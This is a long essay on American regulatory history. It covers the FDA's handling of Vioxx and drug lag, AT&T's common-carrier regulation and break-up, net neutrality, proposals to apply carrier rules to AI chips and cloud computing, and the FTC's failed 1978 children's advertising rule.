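In 2000 Merck gave the FDA the results of a trial in about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Those on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems as those on naproxen, as the company had hoped. But 0.4 percent of the Vioxx patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of those on naproxen. Merck said this was because naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so nobody could rule this out. The Vioxx patients had also taken twice the dose recommended for long-term use.

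The FDA's advisers discussed the results in February 2001 and said that doctors should know about them. The agency could not order Merck to rewrite the label, so the two sides negotiated over the wording, and the label did not change until April 2002. Officials could have threatened to withdraw approval, but under the 1962 law they had to offer the company a hearing before withdrawing it, unless the health secretary found an imminent hazard. Withdrawal would also have taken the drug away from patients who needed it because other painkillers hurt their stomachs.

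Merck voluntarily withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial showed about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events among people taking the drug. Researchers led by David Graham, an FDA safety officer, estimated in the *Lancet* in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Merck disputed the estimate, which applied risks from trials and one large health plan to the whole country. Even a much lower figure would be large for a drug that had passed the full review.

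In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims by Vioxx patients and their families. In 2011 it agreed to pay another $950 million to end government cases, and pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour for promoting the drug for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. The $950 million was about a fifth of the private settlement and less than five months of the drug's 2003 sales.

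The FDA had far more power over Merck in April 1999 than in April 2001, although it knew much more about the drug by then. Before approval, delay cost Merck money. Afterwards, Merck could keep selling the drug under the old label while it negotiated with the agency. Congress reduced this imbalance in 2007 by allowing the FDA to order label changes, require further studies, restrict how companies distribute risky drugs, and fine companies that disobey. Officials still have to notice a problem and start the process themselves.

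### The cost of waiting

Strict review also harms patients by keeping good drugs from them. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, made the best-known attempt to measure this harm in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the 1962 amendments and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the earlier years to predict how many drugs companies would have introduced without the new law, and attributed the shortfall to the amendments. He found little sign that the lost drugs had been especially ineffective. He concluded that the amendments harmed consumers as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on medicines.

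His critics pointed out that the decline had begun before 1962, and that the earlier total included many minor variations on existing drugs. The thalidomide disaster would probably have made companies and doctors more cautious under any law. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tried to separate the law's effect from other causes by comparing the United States with Britain, which did not require proof of effectiveness until later. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America and about threefold in Britain. This suggests that American regulation contributed significantly to the decline, but that much of it would have happened anyway.

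Peltzman's judgement about effectiveness has held up less well. He inferred the value of drugs partly from how doctors' purchases changed over time, reasoning that doctors would stop buying drugs that did not work. But the review of older medicines found hundreds of ineffective products that doctors had kept prescribing for years.

William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, gave the critics a simpler argument and the phrase "drug lag". He found that between 1962 and 1971 nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as were available only in the United States. He later estimated that the heart drug practolol, a beta-blocker, could have prevented about 10,000 deaths a year among Americans who had had heart attacks.

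Practolol was an unfortunate example, because it damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its British maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Other beta-blockers did save lives after heart attacks. How many deaths to blame on the FDA depends on when the evidence for them became good enough. A large Norwegian trial of timolol, a safer beta-blocker, appeared in April 1981, and the FDA approved the drug for use after heart attacks that November. The delay was seven months if counted from that trial, but several years, with tens of thousands of deaths, if the weaker studies of the mid-1970s should have been enough.

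The critics are probably right about the agency's incentives. If officials approve a dangerous drug, its victims can be identified and may testify before Congress. Patients who die waiting for a good drug seldom know that it exists. AIDS activists were an exception, and after they protested at the agency's headquarters in 1988, it created faster approval routes for drugs that treat deadly diseases. The agency's lag behind Europe has since disappeared. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found in 2012 that the FDA's median review took 322 days, compared with 366 at the European Medicines Agency.

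### Fees and future employers

Much of that improvement came from new funding. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications and spend the proceeds on more reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to meet review deadlines. Congress's auditors found that the median time to approve a standard new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. By fiscal 2025 the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million, and fees paid for roughly two-thirds of the drug review programme.

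Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access under the fee laws had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. But deadlines can also lead to hasty decisions. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the finding using their own data.

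A company must pay the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the fee does not buy a particular decision. But relying on fees gives the agency more reason to treat drug companies as its customers. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal FDA officials negotiate performance goals with the industry. Those negotiations have concentrated on speed. Funding the agency from ordinary taxes would weaken this incentive, although it might also leave the FDA with far fewer reviewers.

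Reviewers can later work for the companies they regulated. In 2016, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs and found that 15 of the 26 who had left the agency went on to work or consult for the industry. This doesn't show that any of them approved a drug to please a future employer, and the agency would struggle to hire people whose skills the industry did not want. Requiring former reviewers to wait before dealing with the agency on a company's behalf would address some of the concern without a complete ban.

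If this is regulatory capture, it looks like the weak form. Companies influence the timetable, but they still spend huge sums on trials that often keep their own products from being approved.

### Staff and independence in 2025 and 2026

The FDA is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, and the president can dismiss its commissioner at will. It never had the legal protection against such dismissals that independent commissions had until June 2026. For decades its independence depended mainly on custom and the reputation of its scientists, and the second Trump administration has strained both.

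In April 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, began cutting about 3,500 jobs at the FDA. The agency's *Net Hiring Data* shows that the drug centre's staff fell from 6,044 at the start of fiscal 2025 to 4,888 at the end of December 2025, a drop of 19 percent. The centre for vaccines and other biological products shrank by 18 percent. Fierce Pharma's *FDA staff cuts could disrupt drug reviews* reported that the layoffs spared the people who directly review new products but removed others who handled their records. A consultant quoted in *FDA's drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount* (Eglovitch, 2025) calculated that the remaining employees would need to be 20 percent more productive to do the same work.

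The FDA approved 53 novel drugs in 2025 and met nearly all its deadlines despite staff cuts, according to The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*. But many of those applications were well advanced before the cuts, so the 2025 figures may overstate how well the smaller agency can perform. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026.

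The FDA has also lacked a permanent commissioner since Marty Makary resigned in May 2026. On 17 November the White House dropped its nominee to replace him, Heidi Overton, because she lacked support in Congress, according to *White House drops Heidi Overton's FDA nomination* (Isenstadt, 2026). The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, then resigned, effective 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). Kennedy named Sara Brenner as the next acting chief. Some analysts told Gardner (2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*) that they did not expect a permanent commissioner during the rest of Trump's term.

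The 1962 amendments offer some protection against understaffing at the FDA. Under the 1938 rule, a shortage of reviewers would have let unexamined drugs onto the market. Now it delays drugs instead, which costs the industry money and gives it a reason to lobby for a well-staffed FDA.

That protection fails if the agency's leaders want to approve drugs too easily. In June 2025 Makary announced vouchers that promise a decision within one or two months for products that serve the "national interest". In Newsday's *FDA turmoil* (2026), the former FDA official Michael Blum and the law professor Edward Rubin object that the programme has no clear criteria and lets political appointees choose who benefits. They add that Makary suggested a company's prices could count, although price is not a legal ground for approving a drug. They also say that officials overruled the agency's reviewers to restrict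 COVID-19 vaccines without new data. The FDA says existing law authorises the vouchers, and several companies that received them praised the programme.

A company can appeal in court if the FDA refuses or withdraws approval, but outsiders who think the agency approved a drug too readily must first show that the decision injured them. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the FDA's looser rules for the abortion drug mifepristone because the doctors who brought it could not show such an injury.

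## The telephone monopoly: duties to serve, separation and break-up

Congress worried about telephone companies' power over customers who had no other company to turn to. It never made the companies prove that their product was safe, because telephones carried no risk of poisoning. The Communications Act of 1934 treated each company as a common carrier, a business that must serve anyone who requests service, on reasonable terms and without unjust discrimination. The Act also created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to enforce that duty on interstate service. The largest carrier, AT&T, later accepted two antitrust decrees, the second of which broke it up.

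### What AT&T owed its customers

Under the U.S. Code's *§201. Service and charges*, a telephone carrier's main duties are to provide service "upon reasonable request" and to keep its charges and practices "just and reasonable". The FCC can also order a carrier to connect its lines with those of other carriers. Section 202 forbids unreasonable discrimination between customers or places, and section 203 makes carriers file their charges and display them publicly. This published schedule, called a tariff, covers the conditions of service as well as the price. Anyone who thought a term unreasonable could complain to the FCC, which could replace it.

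AT&T accepted regulation and kept its monopoly. In 1913, under threat of an antitrust case, it promised to connect independent local companies to its long-distance lines and to stop buying up competitors. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that by 1956 AT&T's group of companies, known as the Bell System, controlled 98 percent of the facilities for long-distance service and 85 percent of those for local service. The Bell companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, AT&T's own manufacturer, which relied on research from AT&T's Bell Laboratories.

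Regulators let the company recover its running costs plus a fair return on the capital in its network. Suppose the network cost $1 billion and the permitted return was 8 percent. The company could collect $80 million a year above its running costs, and another $100 million of equipment would add $8 million a year, whether or not callers needed the equipment. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out in 1962 that a company regulated this way often has a reason to invest too much. AT&T also bought equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric. If Western Electric charged a high price, AT&T could profit from the sale and again from the return that callers paid on the purchase.

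To prevent this, a regulator needs to know a great deal about costs, but the FCC mostly settled AT&T's rates through informal talks. According to the History of Computer Communications, the FCC began its first general inquiry into those rates in 1965, 31 years after Congress passed the Act.

Even so, the share of American households with a telephone rose from about 37 percent in 1940 to about 90 percent in 1970. Rising incomes were part of the reason, but regulators also kept local service cheap by making long-distance callers pay some of the cost of local networks.

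### A cup, a radio and the right to plug things in

From 1911, AT&T's tariff barred customers from attaching anything the company had not supplied. The History of Computer Communications recounts that AT&T applied the ban even to plastic covers on the directories in public telephone booths.

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto the mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear. More than 125,000 had gone into use, but AT&T told sellers and users that the tariff prohibited it, and advised customers who wanted privacy to cup a hand around the mouthpiece. The manufacturer complained to the FCC in December 1948. The commissioners heard final arguments in 1951 and ruled for AT&T four years later. They agreed that the cup did no physical harm to the network, but found that it could make the speaker's voice up to 13 decibels quieter, which they called "deleterious to the telephone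 system".

A federal appeals court reversed the decision. In *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956), Judge David Bazelon pointed out that a cupped hand distorts the voice at least as much as the device does, and that the muffling affects only the two people talking. Under the ruling, customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". Bazelon also thought it unfair that AT&T could sell its own devices until the FCC stopped it, while a competitor had to wait for the FCC's permission. Delay therefore helped AT&T, which had written the rule.

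The FCC then told AT&T to allow any harmless device, but it let the company file a new tariff that still banned equipment linking the telephone network to other systems. Thomas Carter, a Texas inventor, sold about 3,500 Carterfones between 1959 and 1966. The device connected a telephone call to a two-way radio, so someone in an office could talk to someone in a truck. When the telephone companies told customers the device was forbidden, Carter brought an antitrust suit, and the court referred the tariff question to the FCC.

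This time the commissioners ruled against AT&T. Commissioner Nicholas Johnson's opinion in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) found that the tariff had been unlawful from the beginning because it banned harmless devices along with harmful ones. AT&T had argued that a company responsible for the whole network needed absolute control of every part, and that outside manufacturers would resist any improvement that made their products obsolete. Johnson replied that AT&T could publish reasonable technical standards and revise them as the network changed.

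AT&T's next tariff required customers to rent a protective device from the company before connecting anyone else's equipment. The FCC let it take effect over Johnson's dissent (*"Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions*, 1968). In 1973 state regulators studied 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' own equipment and concluded that the equipment had harmed service, according to the History of Computer Communications. The FCC eventually adopted a registration system, which courts upheld in 1977. Once a manufacturer showed that its product met technical standards, customers could plug it in. This opened the market to cheap modems and answering machines, nearly thirty years after Hush-A-Phone's complaint.

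Regulatory capture is at most part of the explanation, because the FCC was also overloaded and depended on AT&T for technical information. The 1934 Act helped mainly by giving outsiders a right to complain and then to go to court. Without Hush-A-Phone and Carter, the commissioners would probably have left the tariff alone.

### The Computer Inquiries

In 1966 the FCC began asking what to do about companies that combined computing with communications. Fifty-five corporations replied. History of Computer Communications reports that the FCC's staff could not make sense of the answers and hired the Stanford Research Institute to analyse them.

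The FCC feared that a telephone company would use income from its telephone monopoly to undercut independent computing firms, or give those firms worse lines. In 1971 it ruled that large carriers could sell data processing only through a separate company with its own accounts, staff and equipment. It left services that mixed computing and communications for case-by-case decisions, which became harder to make as engineers put computers into the network.

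A second inquiry, completed in 1980, drew a simpler distinction between basic and enhanced services. A basic service, such as an ordinary phone call, carries a customer's information from one place to another without changing it. An enhanced service, such as voicemail or an online database, uses a computer to alter the information or lets the customer retrieve stored information. The FCC kept carrier duties for basic services and left enhanced services unregulated. AT&T could offer enhanced services only through a separate subsidiary, which had to buy basic lines on the same terms as its competitors.

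Separation required AT&T to duplicate staff and equipment, and made it hard to build features such as voicemail into its network. In a third inquiry, in 1986, the FCC replaced the requirement for a separate subsidiary with accounting rules and a duty to give competitors comparable connections. A federal appeals court twice found the FCC's reasons for the change inadequate.

These rules made it easy to start an internet business. In 1995 someone could start selling dial-up access by ordering ordinary business lines from the local telephone company and attaching modems. The telephone company could not refuse, and the FCC had exempted such customers from the per-minute charges that long-distance carriers paid. New providers needed no licence and filed no tariff, and thousands opened.

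*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman (2024), credits the rules on separation and discrimination with the exceptional growth of internet applications. Opponents of regulation instead credit the FCC's decision to leave enhanced services alone. Dial-up providers needed both, since telephone companies could otherwise have kept them out by refusing them lines, and a duty to file tariffs would have slowed them down. Cheap personal computers and public money for the early network also helped, so it is hard to say how much the rules contributed.

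### The 1956 decree: free patents

In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. The Defense Department, which depended on Bell Laboratories, lobbied to keep AT&T and Western Electric together. Watzinger and colleagues recount that the attorney general asked AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury", and that AT&T proposed licensing its patents. The consent decree of January 1956 left AT&T intact. It barred AT&T from any business except telecommunications and required it to license 7,820 existing patents royalty-free to almost anyone who asked.

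Watzinger and colleagues used the decree to test whether a dominant firm's patents hold back other inventors. A new patent must cite the earlier patents it builds on, so they counted how often other companies cited Bell's. They matched 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 others that had the same publication year, the same technology class and the same number of citations before the lawsuit. For each year *t* they then estimated

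citations(*i*, *t*) = α + β(*t*) × Bell(*i*) + year effect(*t*) + error,

where Bell(*i*) is 1 for a Bell patent and 0 for a matched one. The coefficient β(*t*) is therefore the number of extra citations that a Bell patent received that year.

Citations of the two groups of patents moved together until 1954. Citations of Bell patents rose from 1955, a year after AT&T had offered the licences, and the gap closed around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired. The increase over five years was 17 percent, or about 1,000 citations. Start-ups and individual inventors cited Bell patents 32 percent more, while large, old companies cited them only about 6 percent more, probably because large companies had already been able to negotiate licences.

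But the researchers found no increase in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric, so a competitor that used Bell's patents to make a better telephone would have had almost nobody to sell it to.

The matching makes this good evidence, although citations are only a rough measure of invention. It is weaker evidence of how free licensing affects the firm that loses its patents. Bell cut its own follow-on work only modestly, and Watzinger and colleagues think this was because regulators guaranteed it a return. An unregulated company might cut its research much more.

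### The 1984 break-up

By the 1970s new companies wanted to sell long-distance calls, but they needed Bell's local lines to reach customers. The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, accusing it of refusing to connect rival long-distance carriers and rival equipment, and of steering its local companies' purchases to Western Electric.

William Baxter, who ran the case under President Reagan, thought AT&T favoured its own equipment and long-distance businesses because regulators capped its profit on local calls and it could earn more from the other two. In his view, no rule against favouritism would remove that incentive while one company owned all these businesses. Baxter resisted pressure to settle from the Defense Department and others in the administration, and AT&T agreed to a new decree in January 1982.

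On 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its local companies, which became seven independent regional firms. These firms had to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their lines and could not make equipment. AT&T kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories, and could now enter computing.

Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, found that the local companies soon used their freedom to buy elsewhere, reducing Western Electric's share of their equipment purchases from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986. Watzinger and Schnitzer also compared patents in technologies where Bell had been active with patents in similar technologies where it had not. After the break-up, inventors filed 19 percent more patents a year in the Bell technologies (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 31 percent). Bell's successor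 companies filed about 24 percent fewer, but the number of important Bell patents did not fall.

This is a better result than the 1956 decree achieved in the same industry, and it supports Baxter's view that ownership was the problem. But it comes from one break-up, and the FCC was opening the market in other ways at the time. Watzinger and Schnitzer checked for such changes and think they do not explain the result. They also found a similar increase, of about 15 percent, in oil patents after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911.

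Critics of the break-up point to several drawbacks. Local customers lost the subsidy from long-distance calls, and the FCC added a monthly charge to their bills that reached $3.50 by 1989. Someone with a dead line might have to call two companies to find out which was at fault. Bell Laboratories, which had produced the transistor and the solar cell, lost its secure funding and gradually did less basic science, a loss that patent counts would not fully measure. A single judge spent more than a decade supervising the decree and deciding which new businesses the regional companies could enter. The fear that poor households would give up their telephones proved wrong, since the share of homes with one rose slightly over the rest of the decade. In ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023), Watzinger and Schnitzer themselves warn that a break-up can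 be enormously expensive, and that governments should try it only if nothing cheaper would work.

### How broadband escaped carrier duties

Congress replaced the decree with the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which also contained Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The Act was meant to bring competition to local telephone service. Established companies had to connect with new rivals, let customers keep their numbers when they switched, and lease parts of their networks at prices based on cost. In return, the regional Bell companies could sell long-distance service once they had opened their local markets.

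Rivals had nearly a fifth of local lines by the end of 2004. The established companies argued that nobody would build a new network if competitors could rent the old one cheaply, and they challenged the leasing rules in court for eight years. In 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the rule that rivals depended on most. The next year two of the regional companies, by then called SBC and Verizon, agreed to buy AT&T and MCI, the biggest of those rivals.

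The 1996 Act also wrote the FCC's old distinction into law under new names. A "telecommunications service" carries the duties of a common carrier, and an "information service" does not. Broadband has features of both, because it carries data and usually comes with extras such as email. In 2002 the FCC classified cable broadband as an information service, and Brand X, a small internet provider that wanted access to cable lines, went to court. The Supreme Court upheld the FCC 6–3 in 2005. The majority thought the law was ambiguous and deferred to the agency, as the *Chevron* precedent required. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, compared the cable companies to a pizzeria that denies offering delivery. Within months the FCC gave telephone companies' broadband the same status, so they no longer had to sell their lines to independent providers.

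The remaining fight was over net neutrality, the principle that a broadband company should not block or slow lawful traffic, or favour websites that pay. Mondaq's *Why the FCC's Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down* traces it to voluntary guidelines from 2005, which the FCC tried to enforce against Comcast in 2008. Courts ruled in 2010 and 2014 that the FCC could not impose such duties on companies it had classified as information services, so in 2015 it reclassified them as carriers. The FCC reversed that decision in 2018 under President Trump and restored it in April 2024 under President Biden, as Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* recounts.

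Two months later the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, so judges no longer had to defer to the agency's reading of the law. On 2 January 2025 the Sixth Circuit held that broadband, including mobile broadband, is an information service, as the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains. According to Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025), the FCC will generally have no direct role in regulating broadband unless Congress gives it one. State net neutrality laws remain in force.

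Opponents of the federal rules note that the widespread blocking some campaigners predicted after 2018 did not happen. That may be because blocking was never very profitable, or because California and other states had passed their own rules. Either way, a duty that depends on how an agency reads two definitions is hard for a business or its customers to rely on. Broadband companies gained, lost, regained and again lost carrier status in ten years without any change in the statute.

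### Utility rules for chips, clouds and models

Narechania and Sitaraman want to apply carrier rules to the businesses AI depends on. They divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. When they wrote, Nvidia had 80 to 95 percent of the market for AI chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated cloud computing. A cloud company that also sells AI models could overcharge competing developers or give its own models the best machines, much as AT&T favoured Western Electric.

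Their main proposal is to separate cloud computing from models and applications. They compare this to a 1906 law that stopped railroads from hauling most goods they had an interest in. The alternative is to let companies stay in both businesses but make them serve all customers on equal terms at published prices, which regulators might sometimes set. They also want common technical standards, so that developers could switch models or cloud providers as easily as people now switch phone companies and keep their number.

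Narechania and Sitaraman prefer rules set in advance to antitrust suits, which are slow and deal with one company at a time. They also argue that the Supreme Court has made such suits harder to win, for example by ruling in 2009 that AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell wholesale lines to its rivals at a price that let them compete. The government has since brought antitrust cases against Google and Meta. AT&T's history partly supports their view, since the government first tried to split the company in 1949 and succeeded 35 years later. But the FCC had advance rules during that whole period, and for much of that time those rules protected AT&T. Separation avoids some of this difficulty, because a regulator can tell whether a company owns a forbidden business much more easily than whether it treats every customer equally.

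Cloud computing is the best candidate because providers rent out processing time, which customers can measure and compare, and the conflict of interest is obvious. However, Amazon and Microsoft have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and OpenAI, and full separation could cut off money that helps those developers compete with Google. Equal terms and published prices would be a less disruptive start, but Congress should also require separate accounts, because outsiders could not otherwise tell what a company charges itself.

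A duty to serve everyone equally is harder to apply to chips. During a shortage, it does not determine who gets the first delivery, so a regulator would have to ration the chips.

The telephone analogy fits models least well. A telephone call in 1970 was much the same product as a call in 1950, so a regulator could reasonably set its price, whereas developers replace their models within months. The market for models is also less closed than the telephone network was. Sitaraman's later essay *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* describes how DeepSeek, a small Chinese firm, matched or beat the large American firms with a fraction of their resources. Narechania and Sitaraman reply to this kind of point that even a free model needs chips and a cloud to run on. That is a good argument for regulating chips and cloud computing, but a weaker one for regulating models.

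A duty to serve every customer could also conflict with safety, because a developer should be able to refuse a customer who wants help making a weapon. The Carterfone decision suggests that a developer could publish its standards and refuse harmful uses, and a rejected customer could complain to a regulator. But someone who misuses a model can injure strangers, whereas the Hush-A-Phone muffled only its owner's voice, so a regulator would have to let developers refuse on much weaker evidence of harm than AT&T needed.

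Even if they worked perfectly, carrier rules would hold an AI company accountable for whom it serves and what it charges, and only indirectly for what its models do. Narechania and Sitaraman say their subject is market power, though they hope more competition would also produce models with less bias and better privacy.

They also suggest that regulators could adopt some of these rules under existing law, but that looks much less promising after the Sixth Circuit's decision. Congress would have to name cloud providers as carriers in a statute, since the FCC spent a decade trying to classify broadband providers as carriers under definitions from 1996.

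## The children's advertising rule and the turn against regulation

The FCC lost its authority over broadband because of two definitions in a statute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had the opposite problem, because its power was worded so loosely that its limits were unclear. Its statute has banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in most industries since 1938, but Congress did not define "unfair" until 1994. In April 1978 the commissioners proposed to use this power to restrict television advertising aimed at children. Two years later Congress let the agency's funding lapse and barred it from basing such a rule on unfairness.

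### Advertising to children who do not know what an advertisement is

In the late 1970s American children aged 2 to 11 watched about 25 hours of television a week. They saw at least 20,000 commercials a year, about 7,000 of them for sugared products, according to Westen (2006), in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*, who ran the FTC's proceeding. Three advocacy groups petitioned the agency to act, and the head of the FDA supported them because of the risk to children's teeth. As Beales (2004), in *Advertising to Kids and the FTC*, explains, the commissioners asked for comments on a rule with three parts:

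- a ban on all television advertising to audiences with a significant proportion of children under eight
- a ban on advertising the foods most harmful to teeth to audiences with a significant proportion of children aged 8 to 11
- a requirement that companies advertising other sugared foods to this older group pay for health or nutrition messages as well

A psychologist told Westen's staff that very young children understood a commercial with Tony the Tiger, a cereal's cartoon mascot, as advice from a friend who loved them. The staff reasoned that such a commercial deceived these children even if every word was true, because they did not know that anyone was selling anything. Older children could recognise an advertisement but could not weigh a sweet now against tooth decay years later. The law already protected children from their own immaturity in other ways, such as by letting them cancel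 contracts.

However, Foote and Mnookin (*The "Kid-Vid" Crusade*, 1980) pointed out that the agency relied mainly on unfairness, which had few precedents, rather than on deception, which had well-established limits. In a 1964 rule on cigarettes, the FTC had listed three factors it considered in judging unfairness: whether a practice offended public policy, whether it was unethical or unscrupulous, and whether it substantially injured consumers. The Supreme Court quoted this list with apparent approval in 1972 but did not explain how to weigh the factors. In a 2003 paper for the FTC, Beales writes that the agency then claimed it could act on any one of them.

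### The "national nanny"

The *Washington Post*, usually friendly to the FTC, attacked the plan in an editorial on 1 March 1978, before the commissioners had formally proposed it. The paper said the rule would make the agency "a great national nanny" that protected children from their parents' weaknesses, and the nickname stuck.

Broadcasters and cereal, sugar, candy and toy companies opposed the rule. Farmers joined them because their wheat went into sugared cereals, and cigarette companies joined because they feared being regulated next. Westen reports that the opponents raised $16 million, about a quarter of the FTC's annual budget. He now thinks his staff should have proposed one remedy at a time, because a single large package gave all these industries a reason to work together.

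Associations of advertisers, advertising agencies and toy makers, joined by Kellogg, also sued to remove the chairman, Michael Pertschuk, from the proceeding. He had given a speech about the harm of advertising to children. In *Association of Nat. Advertisers v. F. T. C* (1978), a federal district court disqualified him for bias. An appeals court reversed the decision the next year, but Pertschuk withdrew anyway so that the proceeding would look fair, leaving four commissioners to decide.

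The most effective pressure came through the budget. Congress had to renew the FTC's authorization every few years, and *The FTC in the 1980's* (Riegel, 1981) describes how businesses under investigation exploited this. Unlike a drug company waiting for approval, these businesses gained when Washington failed to act. Congress let the money run out in the spring of 1980, and the agency briefly closed. Newspapers showed its lawyers packing investigation files into boxes.

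### No programme that only small children watched

The FTC received more than 60,000 pages of comments, and its hearings in San Francisco and Washington produced another 6,000 pages of transcript. In March 1981 the staff concluded from this record that children aged six and under could not understand the persuasive purpose of advertising. The staff also concluded that they could not write a workable rule.

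A ban was hard to target because young children watched television with everyone else. A ban limited to programmes with audiences at least 30 percent young children would have covered one network programme, *Captain Kangaroo*. Lowering the threshold to 20 percent would have covered 24 programmes, mostly on weekend mornings, when young children did only 13 percent of their viewing. Up to four-fifths of the audience for those programmes would have been old enough to understand the advertisements. A ban would also have removed the income that paid for children's programmes.

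The sugar rules had a different problem. Dried fruit sticks to teeth and soft drinks do not, so a ban based on tooth decay might have stopped advertisements for raisins but allowed them for cola. Dental researchers disagreed about how to measure the risk of a particular food, and the staff found little evidence that advertising made children eat more sugar. The commissioners closed the proceeding in the autumn of 1981. By then President Reagan had won office, and his choice for chairman opposed the rule. Westen says the commissioners' reasons for closing it were primarily political, but admits the staff had not solved the practical problems.

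Some of those problems were specific to broadcasting. An online service can show different advertisements to different users, so a similar rule today could cover only children, although the company would need to know which users they were. But the rule would face a harder test in court, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that restrictions on truthful advertising must directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary.

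### What Congress changed in 1980

President Carter signed the *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980* on 28 May. Its main restrictions were as follows.

| Subject | Restriction or new duty | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Children's advertising | No rule based on unfairness, in the pending proceeding or a similar one | None |
| Other advertising | No new rulemaking based on unfairness | 30 September 1982 |
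| Product standards and certification | No rule under the FTC's power over unfair or deceptive practices | None |
| Insurance | Studies only when a congressional commerce committee requests them | None |
| Farm cooperatives | No investigation of conduct exempt from antitrust law | 30 September 1982 |
| Trademarks | No attempt to cancel one because it has become a generic name | 30 September 1982 |
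| New rules generally | Advance notice to the public and Congress, and an analysis of benefits, costs and alternatives | None |
| Final rules | Both houses of Congress can veto a rule within 90 days | 30 September 1982 |

The Act also narrowed a planned rule on funeral homes and restricted what the FTC could disclose about companies' business secrets. It capped the money the agency had been paying some consumer groups and others to take part in its proceedings, and reserved a quarter of it for businesses that a proposed rule would regulate, or for their representatives.

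Still, the FTC lost less power than its supporters had feared. It could challenge individual advertisements as unfair, and it could still adopt a children's advertising rule based on deception if it first published the rule's text. Kintner, Smith and Goldston (1980), in *The Effect of the Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980*, concluded that the act had not changed the FTC's basic enforcement powers. They correctly expected the agency to return to individual cases and write fewer rules for whole industries.

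Congress used the veto in May 1982 to block a rule on used cars. Two commissioners told GAO, the congressional audit office, that they expected other interest groups to seek vetoes too. The Supreme Court ended this type of veto the following year.

### A narrower meaning of "unfair"

In December 1980 all five commissioners, including Pertschuk, signed a statement that replaced the 1964 list with a stricter test. Under the FTC statement, an injury makes a practice unfair only if it is substantial, if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it, and if consumers could not reasonably have avoided it. The commissioners dropped the "unethical" criterion as redundant and kept a limited role for public policy, mainly as evidence of injury. Congress wrote the three conditions into the statute in 1994 and added that public policy could not be the primary basis for finding a practice unfair.

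Small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury. In 1980 the pest-control company Orkin raised the annual fee in 207,000 contracts that had promised customers a fixed price for life. Each customer paid only about $7 more a year, but Orkin collected more than $7 million. The company had not lied when it signed the contracts, so the FTC could not easily call the increase deceptive, but in 1986 the agency found it unfair. In the early 1990s the FTC acted against television advertisements that told children to telephone Santa Claus or Popeye at $2 for the first minute. Parents paid for the calls and had no way to stop them.

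The 1978 proposal would probably have failed this test, at least as it applied to sugar. Tooth decay is a real injury, but the staff could not show that advertising caused much of it, and parents could refuse to buy sugary cereal. The case for protecting very young children was stronger because they could not avoid being misled. But the FTC would still have had to explain why misleading them was a substantial injury when their parents did the shopping.

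Luke Herrine, a law professor, argues in *The Folklore of Unfairness* (2021) that the FTC held back because the officials who took over after 1980 did not want to use its unfairness power, not because of the 1980 wording. Beales largely approves of those officials, but he also thinks the agency became too timid in the 1990s and sometimes stretched the meaning of deception to avoid alleging unfairness. Both accounts suggest that the FTC could have done more under the statute than it tried to do.

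### A smaller agency

The FTC had the equivalent of 1,746 full-time staff in fiscal 1979 and 1,667 in 1981, but only 894 in 1989, according to its own figures. Its appropriation was about $66 million in both 1979 and 1989, although consumer prices rose by roughly 70 percent over that period.

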